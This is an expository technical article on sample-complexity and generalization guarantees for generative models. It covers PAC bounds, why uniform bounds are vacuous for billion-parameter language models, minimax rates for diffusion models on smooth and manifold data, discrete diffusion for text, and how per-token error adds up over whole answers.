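# Sample-complexity guarantees for generative models and what they show about deployed language models

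## What a sample-complexity guarantee states

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to bring error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Statisticians and computer scientists prove bounds on that number, often using the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Michael Kearns and five colleagues extended the framework in 1994 from learning rules to learning probability distributions. The extension matters for generative models, which produce text, images or sound, because each is essentially a learned probability distribution. A theorem that tied a deployed model's quality to the amount of data behind it would give a different kind of reason to trust the model than a good test score does, though the strength of that reason would depend on what the theorem covers.

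### Language models as distributions over text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a document gives the probability of the whole document, so the model also defines a distribution over all possible texts.

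The usual score is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 has a log-loss of one bit, and a token at 1/1024 has a log-loss of ten. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) score a document by its average log-loss per token. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has an average log-loss of about 15.6 bits per token.

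Developers build a deployed language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower its log-loss on a very large collection of text. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, using example answers, ratings and reinforcement learning, so that the model answers questions and follows instructions instead of continuing documents. Once the model is deployed, people give it prompts that were not sampled from the training collection. The theorems in this section concern learning from one fixed sample, which is much closer to pretraining than to the later stages.

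### The guarantee, with its quantifiers in order

Suppose a training set consists of n examples that are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example comes separately from one fixed distribution. The training loss is a model's average loss on those n examples. Its population risk is its average loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can observe. The difference between population risk and training loss is the generalization gap, and the hypothesis class is the set of all models that the training method could return. The standard guarantee then has this form:

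*For every distribution in a stated class, and for every δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every model in the hypothesis class satisfies: population risk ≤ training loss + a term that shrinks toward zero as n grows.*

An inequality of this kind is called a generalization bound. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as holding for every distribution with the same shrinking term. When the inequality holds for every model at once, the property is called uniform convergence, and the bound applies to whichever model the training method picks after seeing the data.

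The probability 1 − δ is over random draws of the training set. A guarantee at 99% means that at most one training set in a hundred would be so unrepresentative that the inequality fails, not that 99% of the model's answers are right. A developer who holds one training set cannot tell whether it is a bad one. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to flipping a fair coin a thousand times and seeing only heads, which is very unlikely but has no remedy if it happens. In the name PAC, "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to the permitted error, ε.

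One bound can hold for every distribution, even those in which some cases almost never appear in the sample, because the learner will rarely face those cases later. Petersen and Zech give the example of a shopper who learns to judge coffee but never buys any that costs less than one euro. The shopper learns nothing about cheap coffee, but this matters little because they will rarely have to judge it. The argument works only while the shopper's habits stay the same. More generally, new cases must come from the same distribution as the training examples, which must be i.i.d. Seldin says the results are not valid without these two assumptions. His example of a violation is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

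A guarantee for text also has to define what counts as one example. Tokens within a document depend heavily on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues treat the whole document as the independent unit.

### The simplest case: a finite hypothesis class

Take a single model that somebody fixed before looking at the data, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. The training loss is then an average of n independent numbers whose expected value is the population risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that such an average falls short of its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

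population risk ≤ training loss + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the last term is about 0.015, or one and a half percentage points of error.

This argument does not carry over to a trained model, because the training method chooses the model for doing well on the same examples later used to evaluate it. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) cautions that the formula for a fixed classifier is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used for both fitting and evaluation. Seldin compares this to a competition trial in which each archer shoots once. If enough poor archers take part, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be selected.

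He also gives an example of complete failure. A learner tries to predict from student numbers whether each of 2n students was born on an even or odd date, and it may use any assignment of "even" and "odd" to the numbers. After seeing n students, it can always find an assignment with zero training loss. But it can only guess for the students it hasn't seen, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least 1/4.

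The repair is to make the bound hold for every candidate simultaneously. Let the class contain M models, and allow each a failure probability of δ/M instead of δ. The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is M × δ/M = δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no model in the class fails, whichever one the training method returns:

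population risk ≤ training loss + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The inequality also gives a sample complexity. The last term is at most ε whenever n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²), so halving ε requires four times the data.

When a model is chosen from a class of M models, the guarantee depends on M only through ln M. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets ln M as the length of a label that would single out one member of the class. In the example with 10,000 data points, choosing among a thousand models instead of testing one raises the term from 0.015 to 0.024. For infinite classes, theorists replace ln M with other measures of size, such as covering numbers and Rademacher complexity.

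### A billion parameters

A computer stores each parameter in a finite number of bits, so the finite-class bound applies to a neural network as it stands. A billion parameters at 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10^10 bits, and the number of distinct settings is 2 to that power. Multiplying by ln 2 gives ln M ≈ 1.1 × 10^10 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). With ten million training documents the term is

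√( 1.1 × 10^10 / (2 × 10^7) ) ≈ 23.5.

The loss in this calculation lies between 0 and 1, so an upper bound of the training loss plus about 23 is uninformative. The choice of δ makes no visible difference, since ln(1/δ) is only 4.6 at δ = 0.01. Reducing the added term to 1 would take 5.5 billion documents, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 550 billion.

Log-loss makes things worse because it has no upper limit. A model that gives probability zero to a token that occurs has infinite loss. Lotfi and colleagues cap the loss per token by mixing a small uniform share into every prediction. The square-root term must then be multiplied by the width of the range of possible losses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a uniform share of one tenth, the width is nearly 19 bits and the term is more than 400 bits per token, while guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

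A bound like this is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what is already known. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of an upper limit above 100% on classification error. Lotfi and colleagues use a stricter standard and call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the score of random guessing.

The bound depends heavily on what counts as one example. Tokens are not independent, but if ten trillion of them were, the square-root term for the same class would be about 0.02. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound that permits dependent tokens. It limits a somewhat different quantity, the expected loss on next tokens given the contexts that occurred in the training sequence.

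None of this is evidence that a billion-parameter model generalizes badly. Petersen and Zech stress that the classical analysis supplies only upper bounds, and that a large upper bound does not prove learning impossible or even impractical. Leroux and Marcus (2026) observe in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that neural networks with far more parameters than training examples often perform well on new data, while uniform bounds over their entire parameter space are vacuous. For one model fixed in advance, ten million documents would give a term of about 0.0005, so nearly all of the 23.5 comes from requiring the bound to hold for all the other models that training could have returned.

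Seldin explains that the analyst may divide δ unevenly among the models, giving model h the share π(h), as long as the analyst chooses the shares before seeing the data. The ln M term in the bound then becomes ln(1/π(h)), which is smaller for models with larger shares. Compression bounds, the kind researchers have computed for real language models, give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions.

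### Learning a distribution instead of a classifier

Anyone with the correct label can check a classifier's output, but a generative model's training set contains texts without their true probabilities. A low log-loss on new documents therefore does not by itself show how far the model is from the true distribution. The population log-loss is the unpredictability of the text itself plus a measure of how far the model is from the true distribution, and nobody knows the first part for human language. A generalization bound limits the gap between training loss and population log-loss, but it does not separate these two parts.

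Theorems on distribution learning address the shortfall. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) defines a method as successful if, given n samples from an unknown distribution, it outputs a distribution within ε of the unknown one with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the smallest n at which some method succeeds. Three measures of distance are common.

- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.01, then no event, such as "the text contains a false date", differs in probability by more than one percentage point.
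- KL divergence is the extra log-loss paid for predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. It is the "shortfall" above, and it is infinite if the model rules out something that can happen.
- Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It presupposes a notion of distance between outcomes, which is easier to supply for images than for sentences.

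Whether two distributions count as close depends on which measure of distance is used. If one distribution always produces the number 0 and another always produces 0.001, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite, but their Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. Small KL divergence implies small total variation distance, but the converse is not true.

Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) report in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* the known result that on the order of d/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient to learn an arbitrary distribution over d outcomes to within ε in total variation. That many samples can be collected for dice but not for language, because there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With infinitely many outcomes, no single bound holds for all distributions, so a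 theorem about text must assume some structure.

In binary classification, the VC dimension of the assumed class of classifiers determines the sample complexity up to constants. This dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lechner and Ben-David (2023) proved in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* that no such dimension exists for classes of distributions. Roughly, a whole-number dimension can supply only countably many limits on how fast the need for data grows as ε shrinks, and for any countable list of such limits there is a learnable class whose need for data grows faster than all of them. Theorists therefore have to treat generative models family by family.

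### Worst case, minimax and no free lunch

A guarantee that holds for every distribution in a class is a worst-case guarantee. The hardest distribution in the class determines how many samples are needed, even if it looks nothing like real data. The minimax rate is how fast the best possible method's error on the hardest distribution falls as the number of samples, n, grows. For distributions over d outcomes with no assumed structure, this rate is √(d/n). Without a further assumption about the data, an upper bound that matches the minimax rate can be improved only in its constants.

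Classification has worst-case lower bounds too. For a class of VC dimension k, Petersen and Zech state that every method has some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, its error exceeds the lowest error in the class by more than √(k/320n). No guarantee that holds for every distribution can therefore be better than this bound, but the bound doesn't show that English prose is one of the hard distributions.

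Without any restrictions, the no-free-lunch theorem applies. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) discusses the textbook version, in which the training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. For every learning method, there is then a labeling task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, while some other method would make no error. In a variant in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the error is at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10.

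The proof generalizes the birthday example. If the true labels are chosen by coin flips, any method is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so the method's average error over all labelings is at least 1/4. For at least one labeling, its error must be at least as high as this average.

This is consistent with the finite-class bound, which also holds for every distribution. If the class contains all labelings of 2n inputs, then M = 2^(2n) and the square-root term is at least √(ln 2), about 0.83. Seldin notes that this is compatible with an error of 1/4. The finite-class bound guarantees low error only if a *small* class contains a model that fits the data, and no theorem can guarantee that for an arbitrary task.

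David Wolpert, who derived the original no-free-lunch results in the 1990s, drew the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent when averaged over all possible situations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this, arguing that a uniform average over situations amounts to assuming a world in which the past carries no information about the future. They accept the more modest and hard-to-dispute claim that no method that works from data alone succeeds in every situation where some method would. Every such method is therefore biased toward some patterns, and a learning guarantee holds relative to the class of models that somebody chose. So for a language model, the amount of data alone guarantees nothing, and a favorable theorem always rests partly on an assumption about what text is like or about which models training tends to find.

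### Three uses of a guarantee

Researchers use these theorems to explain why a model succeeds, predict how it will perform with more data, and justify relying on it. A bound that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Lotfi and colleagues sought an explanation when they asked whether large language models merely parrot their training text. A non-vacuous bound is enough to answer that question for the models it covers, even if it is far from the true error. A vacuous bound explains nothing, because it would hold equally for a model that had only memorized its training text.

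An upper bound on error is a poor prediction of the actual error at a given amount of data. The finite-class term falls as 1/√n for every network and dataset, whereas the actual error may follow a different curve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes an emerging body of work that aims to predict actual error and so prefers accurate average-case estimates to rigorous worst-case bounds.

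Reliance is less demanding in one way, because someone who can tolerate 5% error doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 4%, as long as the limit is valid. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) addresses this use when it discusses "certifying" trained networks, and it reports non-vacuous bounds for every large image classifier it evaluated. But reliance depends much more on the assumptions. The cases met in use must come from the distribution in the theorem, and the loss in the theorem must track the harm that the user fears, which log-loss on web documents may not do. Testing the trained model on new data is also an easier way to get a limit. The model is fixed once training is over, so the single-model version of Hoeffding's inequality applies to any fresh i.i.d. sample. With 10,000 new test cases, it limits the error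 rate to within one and a half percentage points of the measured one, at 99% confidence, however many parameters the model has.

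## Theorems on how much data a generative model needs

A theorem about learning a distribution over images or sounds has to assume some structure. Statisticians traditionally assume smoothness, which means roughly that similar outcomes have similar probabilities. Since 2023, several groups have worked out how fast a neural generative model's error falls with n, the number of training examples, when the data distribution is smooth. Much of this work concerns diffusion models. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, describe these and the closely related flow models as the main way to learn and sample from complicated distributions, such as those of images, video and, increasingly, language.

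### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, a developer mixes each training example, such as an image stored as d numbers, with random Gaussian noise in proportions ranging from almost no noise to almost all noise. To generate a new example, a program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. The right direction for each step depends on the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's probability density. The score points from a noisy image toward nearby images that are more probable at that noise level. The developer can't compute the score directly because the data distribution is unknown, but does know what noise went into each training example and can use least squares to train a network to predict that noise. The best possible prediction is the average noise given the noisy example, which equals the score up to a known factor, so learning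 the distribution becomes a regression problem.

A network flexible enough to fit the training loss perfectly would learn the score of the training set, and the backward process would return copies of training images. Such a model can be no closer to the true distribution than the training set is, and the Wasserstein distance between n training images and the true distribution generally falls only as n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. De Bortoli (2022) proved an error bound of this order for diffusion models that almost perfectly fit the training set's score. A useful theorem therefore has to show that a restricted network gets closer to the true distribution than copies of the training set would.

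### The rate for smooth densities

Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, proved such a theorem. Let the data have d dimensions and a density of smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives the density has. The expected total variation distance between the generated and true distributions is then at most of order

n^(−s/(d+2s)),

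up to logarithmic factors. In Wasserstein distance the error is at most of order n^(−(s+1−δ)/(d+2s)), where δ can be any fixed positive number, so the rate is nearly n^(−(s+1)/(d+2s)). Oko and colleagues also proved that no method can beat the total variation rate on the hardest density in the class. Niles-Weed and Berthet (2022) had already proved the matching limit for Wasserstein distance.

A rough calculation explains the form of both rates. If we divide the space into cells of side h and give the density a small bump, up or down, in each cell, smoothness s permits bumps of height about h^s. About nh^d training examples fall in a cell, and that count fluctuates by chance by a fraction 1/√(nh^d), which hides any smaller bump. The tallest hidden bumps satisfy h^s = 1/√(nh^d), so h = n^(−1/(d+2s)). Any method will guess many of these bumps wrong, giving an error of about h^s in total variation,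 which is the first rate. The error in Wasserstein distance is only about h^(s+1), because the misplaced probability needs to move only about h.

The upper bound depends on several assumptions:

- The n training examples are i.i.d.
- The density is zero outside a cube and lies between two positive constants inside it. For images, this makes random static at most a constant factor less probable than a photograph. The density must also be very smooth near the cube's boundary.
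- The score network is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, and the number of nonzero weights grows with n at a rate that depends on s and d.
- Training finds the network with the lowest training loss in the whole class. For the Wasserstein rate, it does so separately for each of about log n ranges of noise.

The condition on the density is hard to accept for images. The theorem allows any constants, but the rate does not show them, and for real photographs the ratio between the largest and smallest densities would be extremely large.

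### How the proof works

Oko and colleagues first show that a network of moderate size can represent the score. A sum of N simple bump-shaped functions, called B-splines, approximates a density of smoothness s to within about N^(−s/d). Adding Gaussian noise to the data blurs each of these functions separately, so the blurred functions add up to an approximation of the noisy density. A small network can compute each one. The proof needs a positive lower bound on the density because the score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, and small errors become large where the density is close to zero.

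They then bound the squared error of the network that training selects. It is at most the approximation error, about N^(−2s/d), plus a term of about N/n that reflects the size of the network class, measured by its covering number. A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the other term. The two terms both equal n^(−2s/(d+2s)) when N = n^(d/(d+2s)). The bound also contains a factor of (log n)^18, which is about 10^23 when n is 10^8. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks for extremely large n, but doesn't give a usable limit for a particular dataset.

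The last step is to convert error in the score into error in the generated distribution. Girsanov's theorem, which compares random processes with different drifts, bounds the total variation distance by roughly the square root of the squared score error accumulated over the backward process. This gives the rate n^(−s/(d+2s)). The faster Wasserstein rate comes from training a separate network for each noise range. Score errors near the end of generation, when little noise remains, matter less because they can move an image only a short distance. Errors at higher noise levels matter more, but there the score is smoother, so a smaller network can learn it accurately.

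Earlier theory dealt with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, that tries to tell generated examples from real ones. Wasserstein distance can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average values under two distributions, over all functions of limited steepness. A discriminator searches for such a function, so a GAN's training objective is already close to the distance that a theorem needs to bound. Tengyuan Liang used this connection in 2017 to derive rates for neural networks that learn smooth densities, and others extended the analysis. Oko and colleagues could not reuse those bounds, because a diffusion model minimizes a regression loss instead of a distance between distributions.

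### What the rate asks for in high dimension

With s = 2 and all constants ignored, the Wasserstein rate is n^(−3/(d+4)), so an error of 0.1 requires n = 10^((d+4)/3) training examples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so d = 3,072 and n is about 10^1025. If the data had only 20 dimensions, n would be about 10^8. A model that merely copied its training set would need about 10^3072 examples in the first case and 10^20 in the second.

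These figures depend on the chosen tolerance as well as on the missing constants. A distance of 0.1 is a very strict tolerance. With pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, that distance spread evenly over 3,072 numbers changes each one by less than a quarter of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The constants cancel when calculating how much more data it takes to halve the error. Whatever the starting point, halving it takes 2^1025, or about 10^309, times as much data in 3,072 dimensions and 256 times as much in 20 dimensions.

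Developers train good image generators on far smaller collections. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound is for the hardest smooth density, which photographs need not resemble. But smoothness of two derivatives cannot explain why image generators work, so something else about images must make them easier to learn.

One candidate is much greater smoothness. In the formula above, 3,072 dimensions would require only 10^8 examples if s were about 511. Liu, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Diffusion Score Estimation with Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain a total variation error of order n^(−(d+3)/(4d+6)) for networks with one hidden layer. The exponent stays close to 1/4 however large d is, so an error of 0.1 would seem to need only about 10,000 examples. The improvement comes from the assumption about the data, because the analysis controls derivatives of the score up to order (d+3)/2, which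 is over 1,500 for a small colour image. Substituting s = (d+3)/2 into the total variation rate of Oko and colleagues gives the same exponent. Liu and colleagues also treat d as fixed and omit factors that depend on it from the rate, so their result does not guarantee that 10,000 examples would be enough for images.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

The other candidate is hidden low dimension. Photographs of one object in different light and from different angles fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, because a few numbers determine each picture. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data likewise lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold, whose intrinsic dimension is far below the number of coordinates.

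Oko and colleagues proved the simplest version, for data that lie exactly on a flat subspace of dimension d′. The Wasserstein rate has the same form, with d′ in place of d. This result justifies the figure of 10^8 for 20 dimensions, although 20 is an illustration, not a measured property of images. Total variation is not useful here because it can be 1 even when every generated image is only a tiny distance from the subspace.

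Real data would lie on a curved surface, and the constants then matter. Tang and Yang (2024) proved the intrinsic-dimension rate for curved manifolds. According to *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis, 2024), that bound contains a factor of D^(s+d/2), where D is the number of coordinates and d is now the intrinsic dimension. With D = 3,072, d = 20 and s = 2, the factor is about 10^42. Including it raises the number of examples needed for an error of 0.1 from 10^8 to about 10^343. So a theorem can have the right exponent and still not explain why models succeed with high-dimensional images.

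Azangulov and colleagues removed nearly all of this dependence. Their bound depends on the number of coordinates, D, only through logarithmic factors, as long as D grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their central observation is that the score depends almost entirely on the part of the surface near the original, noise-free point, even though the noise spreads in all D directions. The amount of noise that interferes with locating this point depends on d, not D. They also show how to approximate the unknown surface from the training data with small patches, each in a subspace of only about log n dimensions, which keeps the network small.

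The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a compact, smooth manifold and that the density on it is bounded above and below by positive constants. The manifold's reach must also be above some minimum. The reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. A sphere's reach is its radius, while a surface with sharp folds, or with two sheets that nearly touch, has a very small reach.

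Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, study the case where the reach is small. At high noise levels a patchwork of flat pieces represents the surface well enough, but at low noise levels the network has to capture the curvature. Their bound on the squared score error contains a power of D. For gently curved surfaces the exponent is at most 2s + d + 2, which is 26 in the example above and gives a factor of about 10^91. The exponent grows as the reach shrinks, and for extremely sharp curvature the dependence on D can become exponential. At least with current proofs, then, low intrinsic dimension alone does not guarantee that a modest amount of data is enough. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that sharply curved data are hard to learn.

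### Text

Text is discrete, so neither derivatives nor smooth surfaces apply to it directly. A discrete diffusion model adds noise by replacing tokens at random, either with other tokens or with a special mask symbol. In place of a gradient, the network learns ratios between the probabilities of sequences that differ in one token. Cho and Wu (2026), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion*, determined how accurately any method can learn these ratios. Write M for the number of possible sequences. They proved that the error on the hardest distribution is at least of order

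M/n.

The error here is the score-entropy loss, which is used to train a leading type of discrete diffusion model. This loss puts an upper bound on the KL divergence between the true and generated distributions. The KL divergence has the same M/n rate, up to logarithmic factors.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, there are about 10^470 possible sequences. The theorem applies only when n, the number of training sequences, is at least 9/4 of M, the number of possible sequences. Cho and Wu note that some such condition is unavoidable, because without further structure the ratios can't be estimated from fewer examples than there are possible sequences. They also ran a small experiment with strings of zeros and ones. With 20 million training strings, the KL divergence was about 0.05 for 5-bit strings and about 1.08 for 20-bit strings, of which there are about a million.

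The distributions used to prove this lower bound are very unlike language. Each sequence independently receives one of two probabilities, (1+η)/M or (1−η)/M, where η is at most 1/3. Every string of tokens is therefore almost equally likely, and a typical sample is gibberish. Knowing one sequence's probability doesn't help a learner predict any other's, so it has to see each sequence many times to find out which probability it has. A model that gave all sequences the same probability, without using any training data, would have a KL divergence of less than 0.06 nats for a whole sequence of 100 tokens. The same model would do very badly on English text, where nearly all token strings have negligible probability and the probabilities of the rest follow patterns of grammar and meaning that many sentences share. These patterns let a learner use what it finds in one sentence to predict another,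 which is impossible with the distributions in the proof.

Cho and Wu also give a method that uses no neural network and whose error, for a fixed vocabulary, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It counts how often each sequence occurs in the training set. If two neighbouring sequences each occur at least log n times, it estimates the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of their counts. Otherwise it returns 1/n. In any real collection of text, though, hardly any passage of 100 tokens recurs often enough to meet this threshold, so the method would return 1/n almost everywhere and learn nothing about language.

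So minimax optimality cannot explain why neural networks succeed with text, since a lookup table is near-optimal by the same standard. It cannot explain their success with images either, since Niles-Weed and Berthet's wavelet density estimator reaches the best Wasserstein rate for smooth densities in three or more dimensions, yet it is not used to generate photographs. A worst-case rate compares methods on the distributions with the least structure, so any advantage neural networks have must show up on distributions with more structure.

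Theorists have begun to assume such structure. Cho and Wu report that Wakasugi and Suzuki (2025) obtained a KL divergence of order 1/n for discrete diffusion by assuming, among other conditions, that the probability ratios between neighbouring sequences stay between fixed upper and lower limits. This is a strong assumption for language, because changing one token can turn an ordinary sentence into one that nobody would write. Other assumptions help much less. In Su and colleagues' (2025) analysis of a related method, which embeds text in a continuous space, the total variation bound falls as n^(−1/(9Sk)), where S is the vocabulary size and k is the number of features in the network. With 50,000 tokens and a single feature, halving this bound would take 2^450,000 times as much data.

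### What training finds

Most of the theorems about neural networks in this section, including those by Oko and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, assume that training finds the exact minimizer of the training loss. Finding it is a hard optimization problem with no general guarantee of a solution. Developers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, and stop after a limited number of steps. The theorems therefore show that the training data contain enough information to determine a good model, but not that SGD will find one. Cho and Wu's counting method avoids this problem because it involves no optimization, but it does not use neural networks.

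In *Improved Sample Complexity For Diffusion Model Training Without Empirical Risk Minimizer Access*, Gaur, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) analyse SGD itself. They split the error in the score into three parts: the error of the best network of the given size, the error from the finite sample, and the error from stopping SGD before it reaches the minimum. They conclude that about ε^(−4) examples are enough to reduce the total variation error to order ε plus a constant due to the limits of the network. Gupta and colleagues (2024) needed about ε^(−5) examples, even assuming exact minimization.

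Gaur and colleagues analyze SGD by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition instead of exact minimization. The condition requires that the squared gradient of the loss be at least proportional to the gap between the current loss and the lowest achievable loss. The gradient then vanishes only at a global minimum, so SGD cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Each step shrinks the remaining gap by a constant fraction but adds some noise from the random choice of examples, which growing batches gradually reduce. Gaur and colleagues call the condition restrictive, but argue that it is among the weakest standard assumptions that give a strong enough guarantee. It is known to hold for some networks with many more parameters than training examples. The theorem assumes the condition and does not establish that it holds throughout the training of a large image or language model.

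The number of examples also contains a factor of W^(2L) for a network of width W and depth L. For a width of 1,000 and a depth of 20, this factor is 10^120. Gaur and colleagues say in their abstract that they eliminate an exponential dependence on network parameters, but this factor is exponential in depth, as they acknowledge in their introduction.

The ε^(−4) requirement is compatible with the lower bound for smooth densities, whose exponent grows with the dimension, because of the constant for the network's limits. Gaur and colleagues assume that some network of the chosen size comes within a fixed distance of the true score, and more data does not reduce this distance. They cite a 2023 result by Jiao and colleagues in which making the distance small takes a network whose size is exponential in the dimension of the data. The difficulty of high dimension is therefore in the assumption about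 the network instead of the number of examples.

Exponents from different papers also can't always be compared directly, because ε can stand for different errors. Srikanth, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) obtain ε^(−2) for discrete diffusion, again under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, but their ε is a KL divergence, as Cho and Wu describe it. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Guaranteeing a total variation error of ε this way therefore takes a KL divergence of order ε², which again requires on the order of ε^(−4) examples.

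## From error per token to error in a whole answer

Developers train a language model to predict single tokens, but people use it to write answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, which researchers call teacher forcing. In use, as *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes, the model continues from tokens it generated itself, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts unlike its training text. A guarantee about average log-loss per token therefore needs a further argument about whole answers to be useful.

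### The chain rule for KL divergence

Let P be the true distribution over texts of H tokens and Q the model's distribution. Both give a text a probability that is a product of H next-token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio P/Q for a whole text is therefore a sum of H logarithms, one per token. Averaging this sum over texts drawn from P gives the chain rule:

KL(P ‖ Q), the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of a whole answer, is the sum, over positions t = 1 to H, of the average KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of token t, given the true tokens before it.

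Each term is the model's excess log-loss at one position, where the preceding tokens come from true text. Teacher forcing measures exactly this, so finding the KL divergence for whole texts doesn't require running the model on its own output.

A small excess loss per token can add up to a large one over a whole answer. At 0.01 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by √(10/2), or about 2.2, which gives no information because the distance can't exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a bound of √(1 − e^(−10)), or about 0.99998. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.01 through Pinsker's inequality, the excess loss must be at most 0.0002 nats for the whole answer, or 0.0000002 per token.

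The actual total variation distance depends on how the excess loss is spread across texts. Suppose the true "text" is 1,000 flips of a fair coin and the model gives heads a probability of 57%. The excess loss is about 0.01 nats per flip, or 10 nats in total. The model produces about 570 heads instead of 500, and the total variation distance is about 0.97. Now suppose a model matches the true distribution on 99% of texts and gives each of the others a probability e^1000 times too small. The KL divergence is again about 10 nats, but the total variation distance is only 0.01.

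### What closeness means for a rare failure

Texts can be scored from 0 to 1 in many ways, such as by whether a proof is correct. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that the total variation distance equals the largest possible shortfall in the model's average score, over all such scoring rules.

A small distance is much less reassuring for rare events. If dangerous advice occurs in one text in a million in the data, a distance of 0.01 still permits it in about one output in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often. A small KL divergence is hardly more reassuring. A model that produces dangerous advice 1% of the time and otherwise follows the data distribution exactly has an excess loss of at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per text. Over 1,000 tokens that comes to 0.00001 nats per token, a thousandth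 of the excess loss in the earlier example. Log-loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to real texts, so bad outputs raise it only by taking probability away from good ones. To guarantee that the failure at most doubles in frequency, the KL divergence for the whole text would have to be below about 3 × 10^(−7) nats. Developers can instead estimate the frequency of a particular failure by testing.

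### When the hypothesis class contains the truth

A learning problem is well-specified if some model in the hypothesis class equals the true distribution. In that case, training on single tokens gives a guarantee for whole texts that does not get worse with length. Rohatgi and colleagues restate this result, which Foster and colleagues proved in 2024, in terms of squared Hellinger distance. To compute that distance, one takes the difference between the square roots of the two probabilities of each text, squares it, and adds up the results. The total lies between 0 and 2, and its square root is at least as large as the total variation distance. For a class of M models and n i.i.d. training texts, the model with the lowest training log-loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

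squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n.

The proof treats each text as a single outcome, so the calculation doesn't use the number of tokens in a text. Suppose a wrong model Q is at squared distance D² from the true distribution P. For one text drawn from P, the average of √(Q/P) is 1 − D²/2. For n independent texts, the average of the product of these square roots is (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, this bounds the probability that the wrong model fits the training set at least as well as the truth does. Applying the union bound to all M models and setting the total to δ gives the theorem.

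The bound can still depend on length through M. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but for a class with separate parameters at each position, ln M would grow in proportion to H. The guarantee is also impractical for large models. For the billion-parameter class discussed earlier, with ten million documents, the bound on the distance is about 2,200, although the distance cannot exceed 2. Guaranteeing a total variation below 0.01 with this bound would take about 2 × 10^14 documents.

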